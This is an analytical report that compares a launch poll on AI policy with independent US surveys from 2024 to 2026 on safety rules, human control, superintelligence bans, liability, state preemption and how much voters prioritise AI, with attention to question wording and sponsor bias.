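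Of AP-NORC's questions, the one about priorities is the most useful for judging the launch poll. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of technological innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Those shares total about 130%, so at least about 30% of adults must have rated both goals highly. The launch poll's paired statements made such people choose between a side that stressed control and one that stressed innovation or speed, so many of those who chose control probably still care about innovation.

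### The closest matches to the launch poll

The table groups similar questions together. It includes a Fox News poll from May and a 2025 Gallup survey. Fox News's pollsters drew registered voters at random from a national voter file. Gallup recruits its panel members through random selection, and it ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the Fox results, and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports Gallup's.

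| Survey | Respondents and selection | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules or speed** | | | |
| Launch poll, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, probably opt-in | Human control, limits on power, child protection, privacy and accountability, or fast development with light rules | 80% to 10% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults, random | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
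| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, random | Protecting the public or promoting innovation as the priority for regulation | 80% to 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults, online, selection not reported | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| **Independent standards** | | | |
| Launch poll, February 2026 | As above | Independent safety standards and rigorous oversight | 72% agree, 12% disagree |
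| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults, random | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slows | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| **Human control** | | | |
| Launch poll, February 2026 | As above | Humanity remains in control of AI | 83% agree |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults, random | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

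Gallup's result is almost identical to the launch poll's. The two polls differed in date, population and wording, so the match is partly luck, but it is good evidence that the launch poll's panel and long statements did not produce its 80%. Each of Gallup's two options had one main idea and an explicit downside. The word "maintain" in Gallup's question may have slightly helped the pro-rules side, since it implies that suitable rules already exist. Vigers and Lall also note that the survey did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

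The launch poll underrepresented nonvoters, but that probably made little difference on this broad question, since Gallup surveyed all adults and found the same level of support.

Quinnipiac found 14 points more support for independent standards than the launch poll did, even though its question mentioned a downside. This is partly because only 5% of its respondents gave no opinion, while 16% were unsure in the launch poll. Among people who took a side, support was 91% in Quinnipiac's survey and 86% in the launch poll. Events over the summer may explain some of the remaining gap. In July, Verasight, the polling firm where Enns and Marshall work, found similar support for a specific version of the idea. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government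 authority to block a risky one.

The launch poll looks less typical on stopping AI development. In that poll, 69% of respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, while only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. The proposals differ, because a company could obey a ban on superintelligence and keep building less capable systems. Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow development, and many people who agreed with the launch poll's statement might have preferred that option if they had been offered it.

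#### Competition with China

A common objection to AI rules is that they would let China catch up. Quinnipiac asked about safety and competition separately. Claims Journal reports that 81% thought safety should come before the pursuit of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of adults must hold both views. The article describes which matters more to them as unclear, but Reuters/Ipsos had asked nearly that question a few days earlier, and 73% chose safe development while 23% chose staying ahead of the world.

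*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from before the launch poll. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News they favored a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The launch poll's broad pair of statements measured this choice between caution and international competition less directly, because its case for speed was mainly about markets and fewer barriers.

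#### Differences by party and age

The independent polls found even smaller gaps on similar trade-offs than the launch poll's broad pair, on which Harris and Trump voters differed by 16 points. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported keeping safety rules, and Fox found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first. AP-NORC reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritize human control.

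Democrats and Republicans differ more when asked to judge how things are going. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans may be reluctant to criticize the government while their party holds the presidency, even if they support the same safeguards. The institute's description of agreement across parties is therefore fair for general goals, but it would exaggerate how much the parties agree on the urgency of new rules.

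The partisan gap on the pace of AI may have grown over the summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). Trump's public opposition to a slowdown may have changed some Republicans' minds by September. However, YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random one, so the difference in samples could also explain much of the change.

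Age sometimes divides people more than party does. In the Fox poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. That 22-point gap is more than three times the gap between the parties. Yet AP-NORC found that adults under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than those aged 60 or older, so the age gap doesn't simply reflect young people's enthusiasm for AI. This may be because many young people distrust both the technology and the authorities who would regulate it. Without launch-poll results by age, nobody outside the institute can check whether that poll shows the same divide.

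### Trust in companies and in government

Distrust of AI companies is widespread, which helps explain why people want someone else to set the standards. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a separate survey with Bentley University in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, while 71% thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. Most people who thought the companies wanted power therefore also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine.

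The public has even less confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively than in US companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to Pew, which asked the same people about both.

| Pew, February 2026 | A great deal or quite a bit | Some | Not too much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 8% | 25% | 59% | 6% |
| US government | 5% | 20% | 67% | 7% |

CBS News found a similar level of doubt with a different question. In *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of respondents said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided.

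These results are consistent with the launch poll, whose paired statements and ratings measured which rules people want, not whether they expect the rules to work. A person who supports independent safety standards may doubt that Congress will write good ones. This mix of support and doubt matters when interpreting terms such as "real oversight", because respondents may imagine an overseer they trust more than existing agencies.

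When pollsters ask who that overseer should be, people tend to prefer outside experts. Gallup's 2025 survey let respondents choose more than one answer, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it. Nearly equal shares wanted the government (54%) and companies working together (53%) to write the rules.

The support for jointly written company rules is surprising given that 72% in the launch poll agreed that companies should not have undue influence over the rules. The word "undue" may explain this, since a person can welcome some industry involvement but oppose too much. People are more suspicious when companies draft the rules alone. In Verasight's July poll, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

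Pollsters also found disagreement over which level of government should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. When YouGov asked about preemption, in which a federal law blocks state laws on the same subject, 40% opposed blocking state AI laws and 31% supported it. Some people evidently want the federal government to lead without stopping states from adding their own rules.

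### Whether opinion moved during 2026

Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September do not show that views on the pace of AI stayed the same, because Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it, while AP-NORC's three main answers add up to 99%. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75%. Asking the same question twice with the same method would measure change more reliably.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
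|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | Within the range of chance |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | Borderline |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Within the range of chance |
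| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Probably within the range of chance |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Small fall |
| Oppose a new data center nearby (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | Clear rise |
| Oppose a new data center nearby (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 | Clear rise |

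Annenberg's two surveys provide the best evidence on rules because 1,241 people took part in both. Between the full samples, the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. This range is wider than necessary because the calculation treats the two samples as separate groups of people.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center therefore also compared each person's answers over time. By this method, support for more regulation rose 3.4 points, with a range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1. Support probably grew slightly, but the data are also consistent with no change. The share answering "too much" stayed at 8%.

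Among the same people, opposition to a nearby data center (a large building full of computers that run AI) rose by about 12 points in four months, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. Data centers can affect people's electricity bills and neighborhoods, while AI regulation remains abstract for most of them.

Much of the decline in public opinion of AI came before the launch poll or can't be dated precisely. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and had barely changed by September. In Gallup's polling, the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share of Pew respondents with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also rose, from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026, while the figure for companies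 stayed at 59%.

Support for AI rules was already high in 2025 and stayed high until at least mid-2026, so the launch poll did not reflect a brief spike in demand for regulation. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, too early to measure the full effect of the OpenAI hack or of September's warnings from AI researchers.

### No independent test of liability

The questions above cover rules, pace and trust, but not who should pay when AI causes harm. The closest is from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. That worry is about prevention, so a person could share it without having a view on compensation. In the health chatbot example, they could think the company should have tested its product more, and want a regulator to force it to, but be undecided on whether an injured user should be compensated.

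Fox found that 54% of voters thought the tech industry should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51% who said the same about the federal government. This result shouldn't be read as support for liability, because a voter who wanted companies to police themselves could have given that answer about the industry and might well oppose new lawsuits against them.

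All the polls that ask about liability or responsibility for harm, including the launch poll, come from organizations with an interest in AI policy or litigation. A pollster without one could still write a poor question, but would have less reason to choose wording that produces a high percentage.

A very unrepresentative sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the launch poll's 72%. If its web panels contained far too many supporters of regulation, its results on guardrails should be well above those from independent surveys that used random samples. Instead, they match Gallup's and fall below Quinnipiac's. Differences in wording could still hide a bias of a few points.

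This comparison can't separate support for liability from support for oversight, because question 19 asks about both at once, and a random sample would face the same problem. Support for safety rules also can't be taken as support for liability, since a voter may think companies that meet strict standards should be protected from it. Quinnipiac or AP-NORC could measure support for liability by asking a random sample whether a company should pay for harm caused by its AI even if the company took reasonable care.

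## How results change with the wording and the alternatives offered

The launch poll compared the declaration's positions with only one kind of alternative, light regulation. Surveys that vary the alternative or the wording can show how much these choices affect the results. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about overseeing advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

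Daniel Colson founded AIPI to advocate oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and its stated aims include using polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The Future of Life Institute published one of AIPI's polls in 2024, in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI*. So although AIPI's surveys are useful for studying wording, they aren't a neutral check on the launch poll.

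### Eight questions about oversight

| What AIPI asked about | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| More focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
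| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government experts testing models for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

AIPI's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), treats the 19-point range as an effect of framing, but some of it probably comes from real preferences, because the questions also describe different policies. For example, a voter might want the law to require companies to test their own models but not want officials to do the testing.

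The report also mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups see different versions of a question, but the crosstabs show that almost the whole sample answered all eight questions. Without separate groups, nobody can tell how much of the range of results comes from wording, or whether earlier answers influenced later ones.

The highest result came from one of the least balanced questions. AIPI says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but this question described the standards option as preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, and listed no benefits, such as faster innovation, for the no-regulation option. Support was 59%, 65% and 71% on the three questions that included arguments from both supporters and critics.

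Wording also affects how much the parties seem to agree. AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls, but its crosstabs contain wider ones. For instance, 73% of Democrats preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, compared with 56% of Republicans. Across the eight oversight questions, Harris voters were up to 17 points more supportive than Trump voters, but on government testing the two groups were a point apart. Some Democrats may not have wanted the Trump administration to do the testing.

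Among voters under 35, support ranged from 44% to 75% and fell below half on three questions. AIPI surveyed only 215 of them, so the margin of error is at least 9 points, and more of their answers than usual may be bogus. Even so, the majority for oversight is much less secure among them than in the whole sample.

### When the alternative changes

AIPI also tested three approaches against each other in pairs: mandatory standards, no regulation, and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe.

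Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A pollster who asked only about the ban and no regulation could truthfully report that voters favor a ban by nearly four to one, even though they prefer standards to the ban by about three to one.

The same people answered each question, so at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. That is two-thirds of the ban's supporters. Most of them evidently wanted some protection and picked the only option that offered any.

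Support for local data center bans also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was to allow data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban new ones in their community. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails, 38% wanted a ban and 47% preferred the guardrails. The guardrails covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not electricity prices or noise.

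AIPI concludes that voters oppose data centers "without rules". That may be true of the 19% or more who moved away from the ban when guardrails were offered, but twice as many still chose the ban.

The launch poll is therefore good evidence that voters reject light regulation, but it can't show that they prefer the declaration's position to every other approach. On liability, for example, the poll could have offered an option that combined strict safety rules with making companies pay only for harm caused by their carelessness. That option might have drawn many of the 72% who chose Statement A in question 19.

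Statement A would probably lose less support than the ban did, since it is closer to AIPI's standards option. AIPI's closest match to question 19 of the launch poll may be its choice between formal review and light-touch oversight, which split 68% to 20%, compared with 72% to 15% for question 19.

The case for light regulation also does better when respondents see it alone. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey in which voters read quotes from public figures without the speakers' names. One came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, who wanted to help American companies win by getting "a lot of red tape out of the way". 35% of voters agreed with the quote and 21% disagreed.

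In the launch poll, no statement favoring lighter rules got more than 16%. Sacks's argument may have done better partly because it appealed to national success, but respondents also had no opposing statement to choose. An industry group that published only the result for Sacks's argument could claim that more voters support cutting red tape than oppose it.

### Why 82% and 21% can both be right about superintelligence

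The launch poll found 69% agreement with prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The Future of Life Institute had asked 2,000 adults about a similar idea in 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted companies to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, or never to build it.

In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, 30% of respondents chose "never". Respondents had first read a description of AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. They had also read that many researchers think the final step to it could take only weeks or months, which may have increased their concern. The survey did ask them to consider benefits as well as risks.

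According to the institute's summary, only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those respondents wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette reports 16% for a broader group that also includes people who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes. The 16% figure is probably a better measure of support for the status quo, though still small.

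The same survey asked people to rate several approaches separately. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support, and an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe got 64%. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both, even though a company can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Separate ratings can show which policies people would accept, but they don't show which one people would choose.

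The June 2026 AIPI survey produced the highest and lowest figures in this table.

| Survey | Proposal | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Other approaches, including normal business development | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies demonstrate control | None | 82% |
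| AIPI, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The 82% and 21% results are compatible because the proposals cover different systems. The ban would stop a company from releasing even a slightly better chatbot, while the statement about control applies only to AI smarter than humans. A voter could reasonably want to allow the chatbot and stop the smarter system.

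The standards option also included guardrails against AI evading human control, so someone who wanted proof of control could choose it without contradicting themselves. At least 48% of voters agreed with the statement and then chose standards over the ban.

Asking people whether they agreed with a statement probably raised the 82% somewhat, since the statement mentioned no costs and no alternative. Fewer people also wanted a halt when they could choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop.

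### Hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people in detail before asking for their decision. In its 2025 survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels considered a rule requiring tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or coverage for medical treatment. Programs that failed would not be approved for general use.

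Respondents read five arguments for the rule and five against, in alternating order. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, but between 59% and 69% also found each opposing argument convincing. The most convincing objection was that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests. After reading everything, 79% favored the rule and 20% opposed it.

This shows that asking about only one argument can be misleading. A group opposed to testing could have reported that 69% of Americans find the worry about biased officials convincing without mentioning that most of them still want the tests.

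The survey also asked how acceptable the rule was, from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". 70% rated it above 5, so at least 9% of adults favored the rule but considered it no better than tolerable.

One opposing argument was that existing laws were enough because a company that made or used a harmful AI program would be held legally liable. 62% of respondents found this convincing, and at least 41% found it convincing but also favored testing. Many people seem to see the threat of lawsuits as useful but not as a substitute for preventing harm.

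The briefing may have raised support for the rule somewhat. It compared the proposed tests to those for new drugs, and several arguments for the rule described people whom AI had already harmed. But respondents also read about AI's benefits, and the last argument before the vote was against the rule. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded in its announcement (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) that the public is wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

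### Concern about speech

In January 2026, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked 1,000 Americans about a possible downside of AI rules. It published the results in February. The survey's best-known figure is, by coincidence, also 72%.

In FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the government's role in "regulating human expression that involves the use of AI". This total includes 37% who were "somewhat" concerned and 35% who were very or extremely concerned. The question was about rules on what people express with AI, so the result does not mean that 72% worry about AI regulation in general. A person could oppose a ban on political parodies and still want safety tests for powerful models.

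The survey had already quoted the First Amendment and asked how important it was for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI, and both could have increased concern. 72% of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned about people's everyday use of AI, so at least 44% had both concerns.

Concern varied with the law in question. About 47% were concerned that limits on AI-generated content could discourage people from sharing on social media, while 74% were concerned that officials could use such limits to suppress criticism. The press release *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) gives the second figure as 72%, rather than the 74% in the toplines.

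FIRE also found that 68% were concerned about laws that would "overly restrict AI usage" instead of holding individuals accountable for harm. The word "overly" pushes respondents toward concern, since few people want excessive restrictions. The question contrasts restrictions with individual accountability, so it isn't evidence for or against company liability.

### The competing polls on California's SB 1047

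In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California AI bill, polled the state's voters within weeks of each other and got opposite results. The bill would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive AI models and let the state sue in some cases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

| Poll, 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
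| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | Opponents only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's question in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) described a law that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and stated that such rules could drive investment and jobs out of California. It gave no argument for the bill and mentioned no danger from AI. The previous question stated that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state.

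The description was also misleading. The bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, according to The American Prospect. The Chamber told the magazine that its wording came from the bill's text on penalties. Even with this wording, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

AIPI's July question was fairer but still slanted. The AI Policy Institute (2024) crosstabs show that it included objections about innovation and small developers. But it also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which could make the opponents sound dismissive.

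After criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%, a lead of 37 points. Voters also agreed more with the supporters' arguments than the opponents', by 54% to 28%. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, the supporters led by 48% to 33%, or 15 points, less than half the original lead.

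*Poll* reports that 80% of respondents to an early August AIPI survey supported the bill's provision creating liability for catastrophic harm. But only 17% agreed with a proposal, which AIPI attributed to Anthropic, that the bill should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted it to enforce safety standards beforehand. As in the Maryland survey, most people did not consider liability a replacement for safety rules.

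### The technology industry's poll

TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes a wider industry campaign for federal rather than state regulation. TechNet hired the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters in November 2025.

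The main question in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) offered a choice between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The national policy was chosen by 71% and the state policies by 29%. The question had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side. The word "mandating" appeared only in the option about states.

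Respondents then rated a series of statements, nearly all of which supported the industry's case. According to one, differing state laws would weaken America's response to security threats. When respondents were asked the main question again, support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. TechNet announced the 75% figure without mentioning the earlier result or the statements in between. The shift was only 4 points, and a majority had already supported a national policy before rating the statements.

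TechNet's summary changed the meaning of another result. It reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The question asked about "national security standards", which few people would expect a city or state to set.

Wanting a national policy is also different from wanting to block state laws, which other 2025 polls covered more directly. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% opposed a ten-year block on state AI regulation, while 73% wanted both state and federal governments to regulate AI. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's online safety, so it has its own interest in the result.

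AIPI's June 2026 survey helps explain how both sides can claim a majority. In it, 50% wanted states to be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 16% wanted no state regulation. AIPI adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could instead add the same 50% to the 16% and claim that 66% would accept federal rules alone once Congress acts.

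TechNet did not ask how strict a national policy should be or who should pay for harm, so its 75% result is not evidence that voters want light federal rules or less company liability.

### Which conclusions hold

| Conclusion | Does it hold across these surveys? |
|---|---|
| More people support AI safety rules than oppose them | Yes, except when a question presented only the opponents' case |
| A particular percentage supports oversight | No. AIPI's eight questions alone produced a 19-point range |
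| Most people want proof of safety or control before AI surpasses humans | Yes, in questions about that condition |
| Most people want to ban more powerful AI for now | No. Support falls from 63% to 21% when standards are an option |
| Most people want only the federal government to regulate AI | No. The answer depends on what happens to state laws before Congress acts |

Company liability has majority support in every survey that asked about it directly. Toscano and Stone also report that about 80% of likely midterm voters want Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children. But none of these surveys asked people to choose between strict liability and negligence.

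An AIPI question from late August 2024, quoted by The American Prospect, came closer than any other to naming a legal standard. It described SB 1047 as making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which resembles a negligence standard. The bill got 70% support, but the question also mentioned mandatory safety tests. No poll has yet tested support for broader liability against a moderate alternative like the one that cut support for an AI ban by two-thirds.

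## Whether these opinions affect votes and laws

A person can tell a pollster that AI companies should be held responsible for harm and still vote for a candidate who disagrees, because prices or health care matter more to them. Political scientists call the importance a person gives an issue its salience. An opinion about AI can change someone's vote only if they know where the candidates stand on it, see a difference, and care more about that difference than about everything else that separates the candidates.

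In the launch poll's broad pair of statements, 80% of voters preferred strict AI rules and 10% preferred light ones. If 2% of the first group and 15% of the second would switch candidates over the issue, those switchers would make up 1.6% and 1.5% of all voters, almost a tie despite the 8-to-1 lead in preference. The launch poll doesn't show how many would actually switch, because its paired statements and ratings measured which positions people prefer, not what they would give up for them.

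### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The 25% in the title are voters who expect extinction but left AI out of their top two issues. About 2% of voters expect extinction and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of the people who expect extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but fear of extinction evidently did little to make AI a priority. "Don't care" is too strong, though, because a voter who could pick only two issues might care a good deal about AI and rank it third.

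Poll figures from around the 3 November midterm elections were even lower. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

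A voter can have several major factors but only one top issue, which may explain why exit polls seem to contradict these low numbers. More than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Similarly, respondents in the launch poll could agree with all 33 principles but had to choose between them in the head-to-head question. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left about 30% for all other issues combined.

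Reason argues that the 3% understates the anger about data centers, because voters mainly fear higher electricity prices and many of them named the cost of living as their top concern. That is plausible for data centers, but it doesn't apply to liability, because voters' electricity bills don't go up when a chatbot company avoids a lawsuit.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters who care about AI may not know which party to support. In an NBC poll taken in the days around the declaration's launch, 20% thought Republicans were better on AI and 19% preferred Democrats, The Washington Times reports. Another 33% thought neither party was adequate and 24% saw little difference, so a majority had no preferred party on the issue.

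AP-NORC's September poll similarly found that few adults thought either Democrats or Republicans had an advantage on AI, even though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to Fortune.

Democrats may have gained an edge on data centers. Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicized a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports. But the sponsor wants candidates to believe this, and people who have just voted for a party may favor it on most issues.

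The CBS News exit polls are better evidence of whether these opinions affect votes. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so they based their votes on something else.

### How advocacy groups used the polls

Advocates can influence lawmakers by persuading them that voters might act on an opinion, even if voters never do. In April 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen published *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a memo that lists more than 20 polls, including some by Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac and others by advocacy groups. The group warns that any lawmaker aligned with the AI industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion".

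The memo overstates some of its evidence. It claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but it also cites 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. It reports that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one, but omits Annenberg's spring survey, in which far more people wanted the federal government to take the lead than wanted the states to. Trusting states more is different from wanting them to lead, but a lawmaker who read only the memo would see only the result that favors the states.

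The memo includes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey but not the launch poll, which was a month old by then. A collection of polls on exactly this subject would naturally have included it, so the launch poll had probably not become a standard reference by April. It is unclear whether anyone later cited it in a hearing, a bill or a campaign.

The Tech Oversight Project aimed its polling at Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, two House members who were drafting a bill to block some state AI laws. The group surveyed likely voters in both districts in mid-May and published the results in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) on 4 June, the day the draft bill came out.

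| Answer | Obernolte's district (866 voters) | Trahan's district (637 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

These respondents answered two to three weeks before the draft was public, so they were judging the group's description of it, and it is hard to favor "weakening" a protection. The stated margins of error, 3.3 and 3.9 points, are those of simple random samples of the same sizes, so they don't account for weighting.

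The answers about candidates deserve the most caution. A Democrat in Obernolte's district who never considered voting for him can truthfully answer "less likely." In the same district, at least 13% of voters opposed weakening the catastrophic-risk laws but were no less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

Preemption gives the best chance to compare opinion with what Congress did, because pollsters asked about specific proposals while lawmakers were considering them.

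| Proposal | Polling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in the 2025 budget bill | 59% opposed | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Preemption through the annual defense bill, late 2025 | 57% opposed, 19% in favor | Congress left it out |
| Three-year block on state laws about AI development, June 2026 draft | Majorities in two districts against weakening state laws | No federal standard by early December 2026 |

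The House passed the ten-year ban in May 2025. In the poll by Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, even Republican voters opposed it, by 50% to 31%. The Senate struck the ban from the bill on 1 July.

The vote was far more one-sided than the polling, which suggests that something besides public opinion influenced senators. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties had lobbied to keep their powers. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The 99 senators therefore included some who still wanted preemption but saw no point in losing a recorded vote over it.

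*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November. The 57% to 19% result comes from a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies that month. Trump voters split 43% to 25%, so about a third had no settled view, and a Republican in Congress could reasonably have hoped to win them over. After the defense bill went ahead without preemption, Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

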